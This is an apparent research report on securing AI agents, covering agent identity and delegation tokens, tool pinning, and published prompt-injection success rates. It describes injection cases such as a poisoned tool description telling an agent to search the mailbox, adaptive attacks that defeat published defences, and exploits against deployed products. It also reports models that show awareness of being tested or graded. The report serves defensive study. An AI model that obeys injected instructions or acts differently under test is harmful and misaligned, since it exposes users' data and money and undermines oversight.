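An agent's name is useful only if something ties it to whoever is using it. Most schemes start with a pair of keys. The agent signs messages with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed naming scheme for MCP and A2A, a short-lived agent can use its public key as its name. Nobody has to look up the key, but the name proves only that the messages come from the same keyholder. Longer-lived agents get a name based on a web domain, such as `aip:web:jamjet.dev/agents/research-analyst`, which shows that whoever controls the domain vouches for the agent.

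The kind of name an agent uses determines whom the other side has to trust. With domain names, the other side has to trust the registrars who assign them, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). With decentralised identifiers, where a published document links a name to its keys, part of that trust shifts to the directory that holds the document.

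*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a central registry that signs an identity card for every agent:

AIC = Sign_GAR(DID_agent ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max)

Here DID_agent is the agent's identifier, K_pub is its public key and S_max is the largest set of permissions it may ever use. The Global Agent Registry (GAR) signs the concatenation (‖) of the three. The identifier is derived from the developer, the code package and the environment the agent runs in, so it carries more information than a domain name. The scheme also makes everyone depend on one registry's judgement and on the security of its signing key.

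A2A's Agent Cards can carry signatures too. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, explains how they work. The signer puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and the spacing removed, so that two copies with the same content are identical. The signature covers that text and identifies the key used to make it. The client fetches the public key from the address given with the signature and uses it to check the card. If anyone has altered the address where the hotel's agent receives work, the check fails.

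However, an impostor can copy the hotel's whole card, change that address and sign the result with a new key. If the traveller's agent accepts whatever key the card points to, the signature will be valid. The agent must get the hotel's real domain from another source, such as an earlier booking, and accept only a key from that domain. Signing is also optional in A2A, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a work on legal infrastructure for AI, calls the protection "a baseline rather than a guarantee".

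### Credentials that tie an agent to a person

The hotel also needs to know whether the traveller sent the agent that is making a request in her name, and whether it may commit her to three nights. Many agents act under the person's own login. *AI Identity* (2026) traces this to two assumptions in OAuth, that a person is present to consent and that access passes only once, from one client to one service. Neither assumption holds for an agent that works overnight and delegates work to other agents. Developers who use OAuth unchanged therefore let the agent reuse its user's token or give it a permanent key with broad access. South points out that services then log the agent's actions as the user's, and nobody can later tell them apart.

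The remedy is a credential that identifies both. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the service where she logs in, and identifies her.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can tell a service where to check whether she has withdrawn it.

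When the hotel checks the three together, it learns that a particular person authorised a particular agent to book rooms until, say, Friday, but not whether she wants this room. The scheme also relies on the hotel to respect the limits in the token, and South and colleagues acknowledge that such a third party can become "a critical point of failure". It also reduces privacy, because the login provider can see which services each agent visits. Credentials that an agent presents without involving the provider would reveal less, but developers have fewer tested tools for renewing and cancelling them.

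Someone also has to write the limits, and South and colleagues propose that the user do so in ordinary language. A model would then translate them into formal rules for the user to approve. In their example, a user allows access to everything about "projectAlpha" except the financial folders. The software that enforces the rules doesn't depend on a model, but a prompt injection could corrupt the translation, and a user reading a long policy could miss the error.

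For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which South describes, adds signed records called mandates. An Intent Mandate records the traveller's instruction, for example to buy a refundable flight under $900. A Cart Mandate records her approval of a particular flight. Her agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself if she has authorised the purchase in advance and the flight meets her conditions exactly. A Cart Mandate she approves in person is evidence that she agreed to that ticket, but one her agent produces shows only that the ticket met her conditions. If she forgot to give the dates, a flight in the wrong week could meet them too.

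### Deciding which tools to admit

None of this helps the agent decide whether to connect to a fare tool it has just found. South calls this problem trust on first contact. The provider has never dealt with the agent, and the traveller may never have heard of the provider. The agent could pause and ask for her approval on her phone before it shares any data, and a standard for such requests already exists. But she would have little more than the provider's name to go on.

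A directory can judge tools on a user's behalf, but the official MCP Registry mostly checks names, and the A2A Registry accepts whatever a valid agent card contains. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers instead route outside connections through directories of vetted tools, while letting users and companies add others. An entry in such a directory shows that a reviewer accepted the tool at some point, by the directory's own standard. Restricting an agent to vetted tools also makes it less open, because it then works much like an agent with a very large but fixed set of tools.

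Anything outside the directory can first go through a trial in a sandbox with no real data. For the fare tool, a tester might invent a traveller with a decoy passport number and see what data the tool requests. The trial would catch a tool that requests the passport number straight away or returns instructions along with its fares. It would show much less about what the provider does with the dates and names it receives, because that happens on the provider's own machine. The provider can also behave well during the trial and badly afterwards.

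Pinning deals with part of that last problem. When someone approves a tool, the client computes and stores a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. Before each use, the client hashes the current definition and compares the two. Suppose the approved description reads "Compares air fares", and the provider later adds "Search the mailbox for loyalty numbers first". The hashes no longer match, so the client can block the tool until someone has read the new text. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends a registry that pins definitions, along with a gateway that rejects any call without a valid token for the right server.

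A hash shows that a tool's definition has changed but not who changed it. If the provider also signs each version, the client can reject a version that an outsider has altered and hold the provider's own revisions for new approval. A person must still review those revisions, including the typo fixes and new features that honest providers release. Neither method covers the code behind a remote tool or the results it returns, so a provider can change either without affecting the hash or the signature.

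### Logs, revocation, reputation and liability

Suppose the hotel agent's demand for another $200 deposit is fraudulent. The traveller first has to find out what happened. If the credentials named both her and her agent, the payment system's log can show who gave the authority and which agent used it. The log may not show whether her agent paid because of a prompt injection or because her instructions were vague.

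She also wants to stop further payments. In the earlier example with two capability tokens, the payment system checks each token whenever an agent presents it, so it can refuse a cancelled one immediately. Other designs let a service check a token without contacting anyone, which is faster and suits agents from different organisations. South describes revocation in these designs as largely unsolved, because there is no clear mechanism for notifying agents further down the chain. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is meant to send these notifications almost immediately. South also suggests limiting a token to a fixed number of uses, since a fast agent can do a lot of damage before its token expires.

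The next traveller could check a provider's reputation before using it. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries that record agents' identities and reputations so that strangers can choose among agents. Blockchains make such records hard to alter, but Zhu and colleagues caution that blockchains cannot establish whether information is true or a tool call is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that reputation tends to favour established agents and reacts slowly to leaks, which are hard to trace. If spam arrives after the trip, the traveller can't easily tell whether the airline, the hotel or the fare tool sold her address. A provider with a ruined reputation can also register under a new name, unless registration is expensive or tied to a real company. Making registration more expensive would also keep out some honest newcomers.

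Liability gives a wronged party a remedy rather than only a warning. South and colleagues review the law of agency, which governs when a principal is answerable for someone who acts on their behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by what an agent reasonably seemed entitled to do, even if the principal never permitted it. They also discuss a case in which Air Canada's online chatbot gave wrong information. The airline argued that it wasn't liable, but the judge held it responsible because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. By similar reasoning, a hotel might have to honour a price its booking agent quoted.

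The doctrine could also work against the traveller, who might have to pay for a suite that her agent seemed entitled to book. A verifiable delegation token would help her, because the hotel could have seen the agent's limits before accepting the booking. Most US states also have an electronic transactions law that can release people from mistakes they make with an automated system if it offers no way to correct them. But South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will apply ideas such as intent and consent to AI agents.

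A court also needs a defendant. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which agents would do business, and a national registry of their owners and public keys. An agent would sign its credential, and the other side would check the signature against the registry in roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. The proposal compares this to the certificate checks that browsers make billions of times a day. Unlike a browser certificate, which normally identifies only a domain, a registry entry would identify an owner. The traveller would know whom to pursue, but pursuing a foreign company over $200 would rarely be worth the cost.

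### Permissions that outlast trust

The hotel's agent could pass every check on Monday and read a hostile message from another guest on Tuesday, and its name, signature and credentials would all still be valid. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, calls this the trust-authorisation mismatch. A system typically checks an agent once, when it logs in, and gives it a fixed set of permissions, even though the agent's trustworthiness changes with what it reads. An agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on whose instructions it follows.

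Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that no checker can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within its permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and deletes the system's files if and only if the program eventually stops. A perfect checker would have to determine whether the program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this.

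The proof is weaker evidence against fixed permissions than Shi and colleagues suggest, because a runtime monitor can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, without having to predict it. The email example supports their view better. Both uses of the permission begin with the same allowed action, so a monitor that checks only the permission will let both through.

Their alternative is to recalculate trust before each action. An action may go ahead only if

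SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R_P

is high enough, where SMR stands for safety margin ratio. T_B is the trust in the agent's information, T_I the trust in its plan, and R_P the potential for damage. A high ratio lets the agent act alone, a middling one sends the decision to the user, and a low one blocks the action.

Suppose the system acts alone at a score of 2 or above, asks the traveller to confirm between 1 and 2, and refuses below 1. With trust scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a risk of 0.3, a small deposit scores 2.4 and goes through. If a message from an unknown sender then lowers the first trust score to 0.4, the same deposit scores about 1.07 and needs her confirmation. At that lower trust score, sending her passport scan, which has a risk of 0.6, scores about 0.53, so the system refuses.

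The arithmetic is simple, but the trust scores are hard to get right. A model that estimates them may be fooled by the same deception as the agent. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's problem, where a real deposit policy and an invented one look identical, both would get the same score. The formula would still help with messages whose origin is visibly doubtful, and it would let an agent lose authority during a task without losing its identity.

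### What developers and standards bodies have done so far

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 describes identity as one part of a wider practice, with responsibility divided among model developers, companies that deploy agents, providers of tools and harnesses, outside services that agents visit, and users. Some developers let users give a tool one-time access, or run an agent logged out, with none of their credentials. The brief also recommends audit logs where appropriate, and suggests that merchants may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has. It gives no figures on how well these measures work, and notes that the security of such access controls depends on how carefully people implement them.

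The Forum lists identity management among the open research questions. Existing login standards assume that an application behaves predictably and that there is a single authenticated party, either a person or a machine. An agent acting for a person fits neither assumption well. South found that the standards work adequately when one organisation controls the agent, its tools and the login system, but leave serious gaps when an agent works across organisations, as the agent booking the conference trip does from its first fare search.

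Official work on agents is at an early stage. The Forum considers the older frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its digital identity guidelines, still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. NIST has also asked for information on AI agent security, and Anthropic responded in March 2026. In May the US National Security Agency published security guidance for MCP. According to Dhamsania, the agency and Microsoft both favour handling identity, permissions and logs in a layer in front of all of a company's MCP servers, so that security doesn't depend on each server's developer.

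Technical bodies were working on narrower parts of the problem when South surveyed their work in October 2025. A proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force called Web Bot Auth would let agents sign their web requests, so that a site could admit identified agents and still block anonymous bots. Another draft would let companies create and delete agents' accounts through the same system they use for employees. Vendors such as Microsoft and Okta were selling their own identity systems for agents, but these systems had limited ability to work together. If that continues, the traveller's agent may need a different identity for each airline and hotel.

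### Origin and honesty

Critics of this approach object that a signature proves where something came from, not that it is honest. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a study of Agent Card security, states that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about an agent's abilities, text that manipulates its search ranking, or instructions aimed at the model that reads the card. A dishonest provider of the fare tool can likewise register a domain, publish a valid key, sign a poisoned description and keep it unchanged so that its hash always matches.

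Defenders reply that a known origin makes punishment possible. A directory can remove the provider and block its key, a payment company can stop serving it, and a court can order its owner to pay. That threat should deter businesses that want to keep trading, probably including most hotels and airlines. It should deter a thief much less if the thief can open a new company for a few dollars and make a profit from a single week of theft.

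The reply also requires rules that settle in advance who bears a loss. A cardholder doesn't have to investigate an unfamiliar shop, because contracts among the shop, the banks and the card network set such rules for fraud. A2A has no equivalent, since it leaves the legal relationship between the two organisations outside the protocol, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out. The traveller can get this protection for the $200 deposit by paying through a card network. But no such arrangement covers the dates she will be away from home, which her agent has to give to every fare tool it tries.

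## How often attacks on the newest models succeed, and whether that is low enough

Card networks can refund victims of fraud because fraud affects a small enough share of payments for fees to cover the losses. How often attacks on agents succeed partly determines whether something similar could work for them. People who expect better-trained models to be safe enough can point to tests in which fewer than 1% of attempts now work. Willison and other sceptics reply that an attacker can keep trying until one works. Both can be right about the same test, so it matters a lot what the testers counted.

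Developers publish most of these figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The main results below are for models released between November 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 came out in November 2026 and may do better or worse. Google's models are harder to compare because, according to VentureBeat, the company gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

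### How the tests work

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, shows the basic method. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who later developed CaMeL, built it in 2024 from simulated services such as a bank and a mailbox. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the file with the bill also contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. Software then checks the simulated account for both payments. The benchmark measures usefulness as well as security, so an agent that refuses to act scores poorly on usefulness.

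AgentDojo's standard attacks insert different goals into a few templates, so a model can learn to ignore the familiar wording and still obey an attack that is worded differently. Old tests also stop showing differences between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Claude models have saturated most public injection benchmarks, and Anthropic has retired one it used for several releases because the models' scores on it were at or near the maximum.

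Public competitions produce newer attacks. Dziemian and colleagues analysed one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it, so these rates are lower than they would be if every harmful action counted.

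Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, also collects attacks into fixed sets for testing other models. The set Anthropic now uses has 28 scenarios, in which an attacker tries to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. It contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked well across different models.

That choice has a large effect on the results. In the competition, which counted every failed attempt, 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for single attempts on the same model in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. The scenarios also differed, but a ninefold gap for one model shows that a success rate means little without a description of the attacks.

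### The Attacker Moves Second

A fixed set of attacks cannot include any designed for a defence that was built later. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr and colleagues, shows how much this matters. The team, which included members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, extra training and filters that screen text for attacks. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been close to zero.

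The team then attacked each defence with methods that learn from its responses. Some used the model's internal calculations to find better wording, some used reinforcement learning, and others had a language model propose attacks and keep the most promising ones. People also attacked the defences in a competition with prize money. The attack success rate rose above 90% against most of the twelve defences, because the designers' own tests had mostly used attacks that took no account of how the defences worked.

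Later work supports the result, though it did not repeat the whole experiment. Two of the twelve defenses, Meta's Prompt Guard detector and its SecAlign model, also did badly in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 2026 tests. Their adaptive attacker raised its success rate to 96.7% against an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the original paper predates both GPT-Red and the safeguards that Anthropic tested with Opus 5, so its 90% figure does not apply to them.

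Anthropic cites the paper as a reason to distrust fixed sets of attacks, and it also tests its models against attackers that adapt. For coding and computer use (operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard), it uses Shade, a Gray Swan system that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. For web browsing, Anthropic uses attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments that it kept out of training.

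These tests differ in how closely the attacker has studied its target. In the coding test, Shade practised on earlier models before Anthropic ran it against Opus 5, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. When Anthropic published the card, it had also not yet opened its usual bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the newest model directly.

### What the developers report

On Gray Swan's fixed set, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports the chance that an attacker finds at least one successful attack within 15 attempts:

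| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran the comparison, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards, while its rivals' public services may have had some. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The best result, 0.2% of 1,130 attacks, is only two or three successes if Anthropic ran each attack once.

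OpenAI's own tests ranked its three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These differences are small enough that they may depend on the choice of environments, but on Gray Swan's set attacks succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. A developer who relied on OpenAI's figures to pick the most resistant model would therefore choose Luna, which did worst on Gray Swan's test.

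OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relies on a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card for two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It reports results that imply 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded against Sol and 4.20% against Luna. If OpenAI used the same test as in August, Sol's failure rate fell by about a quarter from the previous generation, while Luna's rose.

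Anthropic breaks down its results by the kind of work the agent does. These are the rates for Opus 5 when it reasons before acting:

| Setting | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

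The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browsing test, Anthropic used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack then has to get past two checks, one on tool results and one on the agent's actions.

The zero success rate therefore applies to the whole product, not to the model. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded in the browsing test, compared with 0.93% on Sonnet 5, a less capable model. With auto mode, none succeeded against either. This is good evidence that protection outside the model helps, but auto mode's classifier would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

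Zero successes in 129 scenarios also don't prove that the true rate is zero. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. So the result is just about compatible with a rate that high, even before anyone designs new attacks.

### The trend since February

Computer use shows the clearest improvement. In February 2026, a single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's card. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic probably used 14 scenarios, as it did in July, and perhaps the same ones. In the July test, 7.14% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in half the scenarios.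 On Opus 5, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one scenario.

If the tests are comparable, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 33 in less than six months. This is a much better measure of progress than comparing February's 17.8% with July's 0.2%, because the July figure comes from a different test with a different kind of attacker.

A perfect score in one coding test can be a poor guide to how well the next model will resist a better attacker. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, through 200 attempts. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade's attacks had succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 38 of 40 when the model did not reason first. Either the attacks had become stronger or the model had become weaker.

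A model's resistance also varies between tests. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's set but far worse in the browser. On LivePI, another injection benchmark, attack success rates in May 2026 ranged from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026).

### What happens when the attacker tries again

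If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The reported rates are consistently lower than this formula predicts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
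| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, current Gray Swan set | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The last row probably reflects large differences in how vulnerable situations are. An attacker soon succeeds in a vulnerable situation but keeps failing in a well-defended one. Rounding doesn't explain the figure, because even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

In the computer-use test on Opus 5, for example, Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, an average of 0.54%. All of the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%, compared with zero in the other 13.

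Suppose, as a hypothetical, that only one of Gray Swan's 28 scenarios is vulnerable and that each attempt there succeeds 5.6% of the time. A single attempt at a random scenario would then have a 0.2% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at the same scenario succeeds would be 2.1%, which is close to what Anthropic reported. With a thousand attempts at the same scenario, that chance would rise only to 3.6%, because the other 27 scenarios are completely safe.

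Now suppose the agent meets a thousand attacks, each in a newly chosen scenario. The vulnerable scenario comes up repeatedly, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 86%, as the formula for independent attempts predicts. An average success rate of 0.2% per attack can therefore produce a total risk of 3.6% or 86%, depending on how varied the agent's encounters are.

An agent with two fixed tools faces roughly the same few situations every day. Its developer can look for and fix the vulnerable ones, and an attacker who fails repeatedly may keep failing. An open-ended agent keeps entering new situations as it connects to new tools and agents, so its risk over repeated attempts is likely to grow more like it would if the attempts were independent. An attacker who has found a vulnerable scenario can also recreate it on purpose. In the invented example, 100 attempts in that scenario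 would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once.

### From test rates to real exposure

TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. Ordinary users should face a much lower risk per page than the tests suggest, because most pages contain no attack. Anthropic adds that its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic also chose browsing environments in which the agent would always see the attack.

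If an agent reads 100 pages or messages a day, and one in 10,000 contains an attack aimed at agents like it, it would encounter three or four attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.2% per attack, the chance that one succeeds during the year is about 0.7%. A company with a million such users would see about 7,300 successful attacks a year. The user and the company can reasonably disagree about whether the agent is safe enough.

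There are also reasons to raise the estimate. Attackers can practise on their own copies of popular agents, so people using a standard product get less protection from attackers' unfamiliarity with the deployment than a company with an internal system does. A model might also be more careful when it recognises a test, in which case tests could understate how often attacks succeed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was less likely than its recent predecessors to say it suspected a test, though analysis of its internal activity revealed some unvoiced awareness of graders. Neither finding shows that this awareness changed the injection results.

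The tests also leave out milder harm. Gray Swan's scenarios concern irreversible actions such as data theft and unintended payments. A false review that leads the conference traveller's agent to book a worse flight for $200 more would probably not count. Yet an airline or reseller might find that attack the most profitable.

### Breaks in deployed agents

A low attack success rate for the model does not guarantee a low rate for the product built on it, because attackers can exploit the surrounding software. In 2025, a flaw called EchoLeak allowed an email with hidden text to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking anything. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. Cross explains that the way the framework turned the model's output into tool calls allowed an injection to run unauthorised code.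 Testing the same model in a different harness would not reveal either flaw.

Sonnet 5 had some of the lowest attack success rates in Anthropic's coding tests, where 0.31% of Shade's attempts succeeded without safeguards. The "Friendly Fire" attack still worked on Claude Code running Sonnet 5. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which summarises an August post by Willison, reports that an attack on Claude Code's auto mode with Opus 5 worked 80% of the time.

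These results are consistent with Anthropic's figures. A test rate averages many attacks, most of which fail, while researchers publish the one that works. The 80% is the success rate of a finished exploit in one setting, and the zero successes in 129 browsing scenarios come from another. But an attacker needs only one finished exploit, so the average rate is more useful for estimating how much work it takes to find one than for predicting what happens once someone has it.

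### How low is low enough

Whether these success rates are low enough depends on how much a successful attack costs the victim and how much an attempt costs the attacker. Suppose the traveller's agent can spend $1,500, and an attacker who takes it over gets all of it. At a success rate of 0.2%, each attack that reaches such an agent earns an average of $3. If each of these attacks costs the attacker one cent, they are profitable as long as the success rate is above one in 150,000. Of the rates reported above, only the zeros are lower than this, and a few thousand attempts are too few to show that the true rate is that low.

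A spending limit is a cheaper way to reduce what an attacker can expect to earn. If the payment system lets the agent spend no more than $50 with an unfamiliar merchant, an attacker with the same 0.2% success rate earns an average of ten cents per attempt instead of $3. A developer who halves the success rate through better training and halves the possible loss through tighter limits cuts the expected loss to a quarter. On these numbers, neither measure alone stops a patient thief, but together with refunds and some risk of detection, they could make small purchases about as safe as other online shopping.

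This reasoning doesn't hold for losses that nobody can cap or refund. If a hospital lets an agent read a million patient records, one successful attack might expose all of them. For such a system, 0.2% is far too high, and so is the lowest rate that a test of ordinary size could establish.

### Tests without tool discovery

Anthropic doesn't describe any prompt injection test in which the agent searches for a tool and adds it. Its card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, which leaves out tool descriptions. AgentDojo gives the agent its tools at the start. TechRepublic's list of indirect attacks from OpenAI's work includes those that arrive through emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses. The published rates therefore apply best to an agent whose tools are not malicious themselves but sometimes return text containing malicious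 instructions.

A dishonest provider has advantages that these tests don't give an attacker. Its description can stay in the context throughout the task, and each call lets it send hostile text again. If the traveller's agent calls the fare tool 20 times and each result has an independent 0.2% chance of taking control, the total risk is 3.9%. The attempts would probably not be independent, but the provider also sees what the agent sends with each call and can adjust the next result. It therefore has the feedback and repeated attempts that Anthropic expects most attackers to lack.

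Discovery could also lower the rate if the harness inspected new tools more strictly than ordinary web pages. Without a test that includes discovery, nobody can tell which effect is larger. An attack success rate would also leave out some of the harm. For example, the agent may enter private details in the fare tool's "travel notes" field, which would not count as a successful attack because the provider injects no instruction to get them.

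## Whether permissions can be set for tools nobody foresaw

A spending limit works the same way whichever tool an agent uses, because the payment system enforces it. Most other permissions apply to particular tools and data, and someone has to choose them. Nobody can do that in advance for a tool the agent finds in the middle of a task.

Suppose the traveller's conference is abroad. Her agent reads on the conference website that she needs a visa, and that the consulate takes appointments only through outside booking services. She didn't know this, and her agent has no tool for booking an appointment. A service in the registry requires her passport number, a photograph and a $90 fee. CaMeL and the fence theorem both depend on a plan made before the agent reads any untrusted content, but the agent learned about the visa from untrusted content. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose model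 chooses each call as it goes, which is how most agents would handle the visa. If the planning model reads the website in order to change the plan, a hostile sentence on the website can change the plan too.

Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists as a basic difficulty that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority. Chen and colleagues conclude that authority "cannot be fully specified in advance" for agents that outsiders can extend. The Frontier Model Forum counts least privilege that adapts to the task among the unsolved problems. Sceptics infer that firm limits must either stop such an agent or be relaxed. Defenders reply that permissions can change during a task as long as firm rules govern the changes. This raises the question, which computer scientists took up in the 1970s, of whether anyone can work out in advance what permissions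 those changes will eventually produce.

### The theorem of 1976

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe permissions with an access matrix, a table of who may do what. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. In their example, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

| | Code | Data |
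|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Subjects have columns too, since one program can hold rights over another, but those columns are empty here. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then takes a few simple steps, such as adding a right or creating a subject. In this example, anyone who creates a file owns it, and only the owner can give others rights to it.

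A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell of the table where it was not before. Owners give away rights on purpose, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before looking for leaks. With Sam removed, a third user, Ann, can never read Data, because only an owner can share the file and Joe doesn't own it. If the system had another command that let any reader of a file pass on the right to read it, Joe could give Ann access.

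Both answers are easy to find by hand, but no procedure can find the answer for every system. The proof uses commands that make the table work as a computer. Each memory cell of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, becomes a subject. Ownership links each cell to the next, and the rights a cell holds over itself record its contents and the machine's current state. When the machine needs more memory, a command creates another subject. A particular right then leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always predict leaks could also predict whether any program will finish, which Turing proved impossible. Writing a separate procedure for each system doesn't help, because for at least one system no procedure gives the right answer for every starting table.

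The question is decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, because the table then can't grow. Deciding it still probably takes exponential time in the worst case. The question is also decidable if every command takes only one step, but such a system can't create a file and record its owner in the same command, and Harrison and colleagues call it unrealistic.

An open-ended agent does both things that make the general question hard. It adds a subject to the table whenever it connects to a new server, and it passes on rights whenever it hands over work. No universal checker can take any set of permission rules and always report correctly whether a right can leak. A particular agent platform may still be secure, and developers may be able to prove it. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification",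 who would just have to consider restricted or individual cases.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a related limit for a gatekeeper that must approve programs written by an agent. No finite set of rules backed by machine-checkable evidence will approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unresolved at the time. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. A gatekeeper can instead use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and accept that the list will omit some harmless programs.

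### Restricted systems that can be analysed

In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the question is not only decidable but quick to answer. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes how it works. A network of arrows shows which rights each subject has over other subjects and objects, and only four rules can change it:

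- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right which that thing holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

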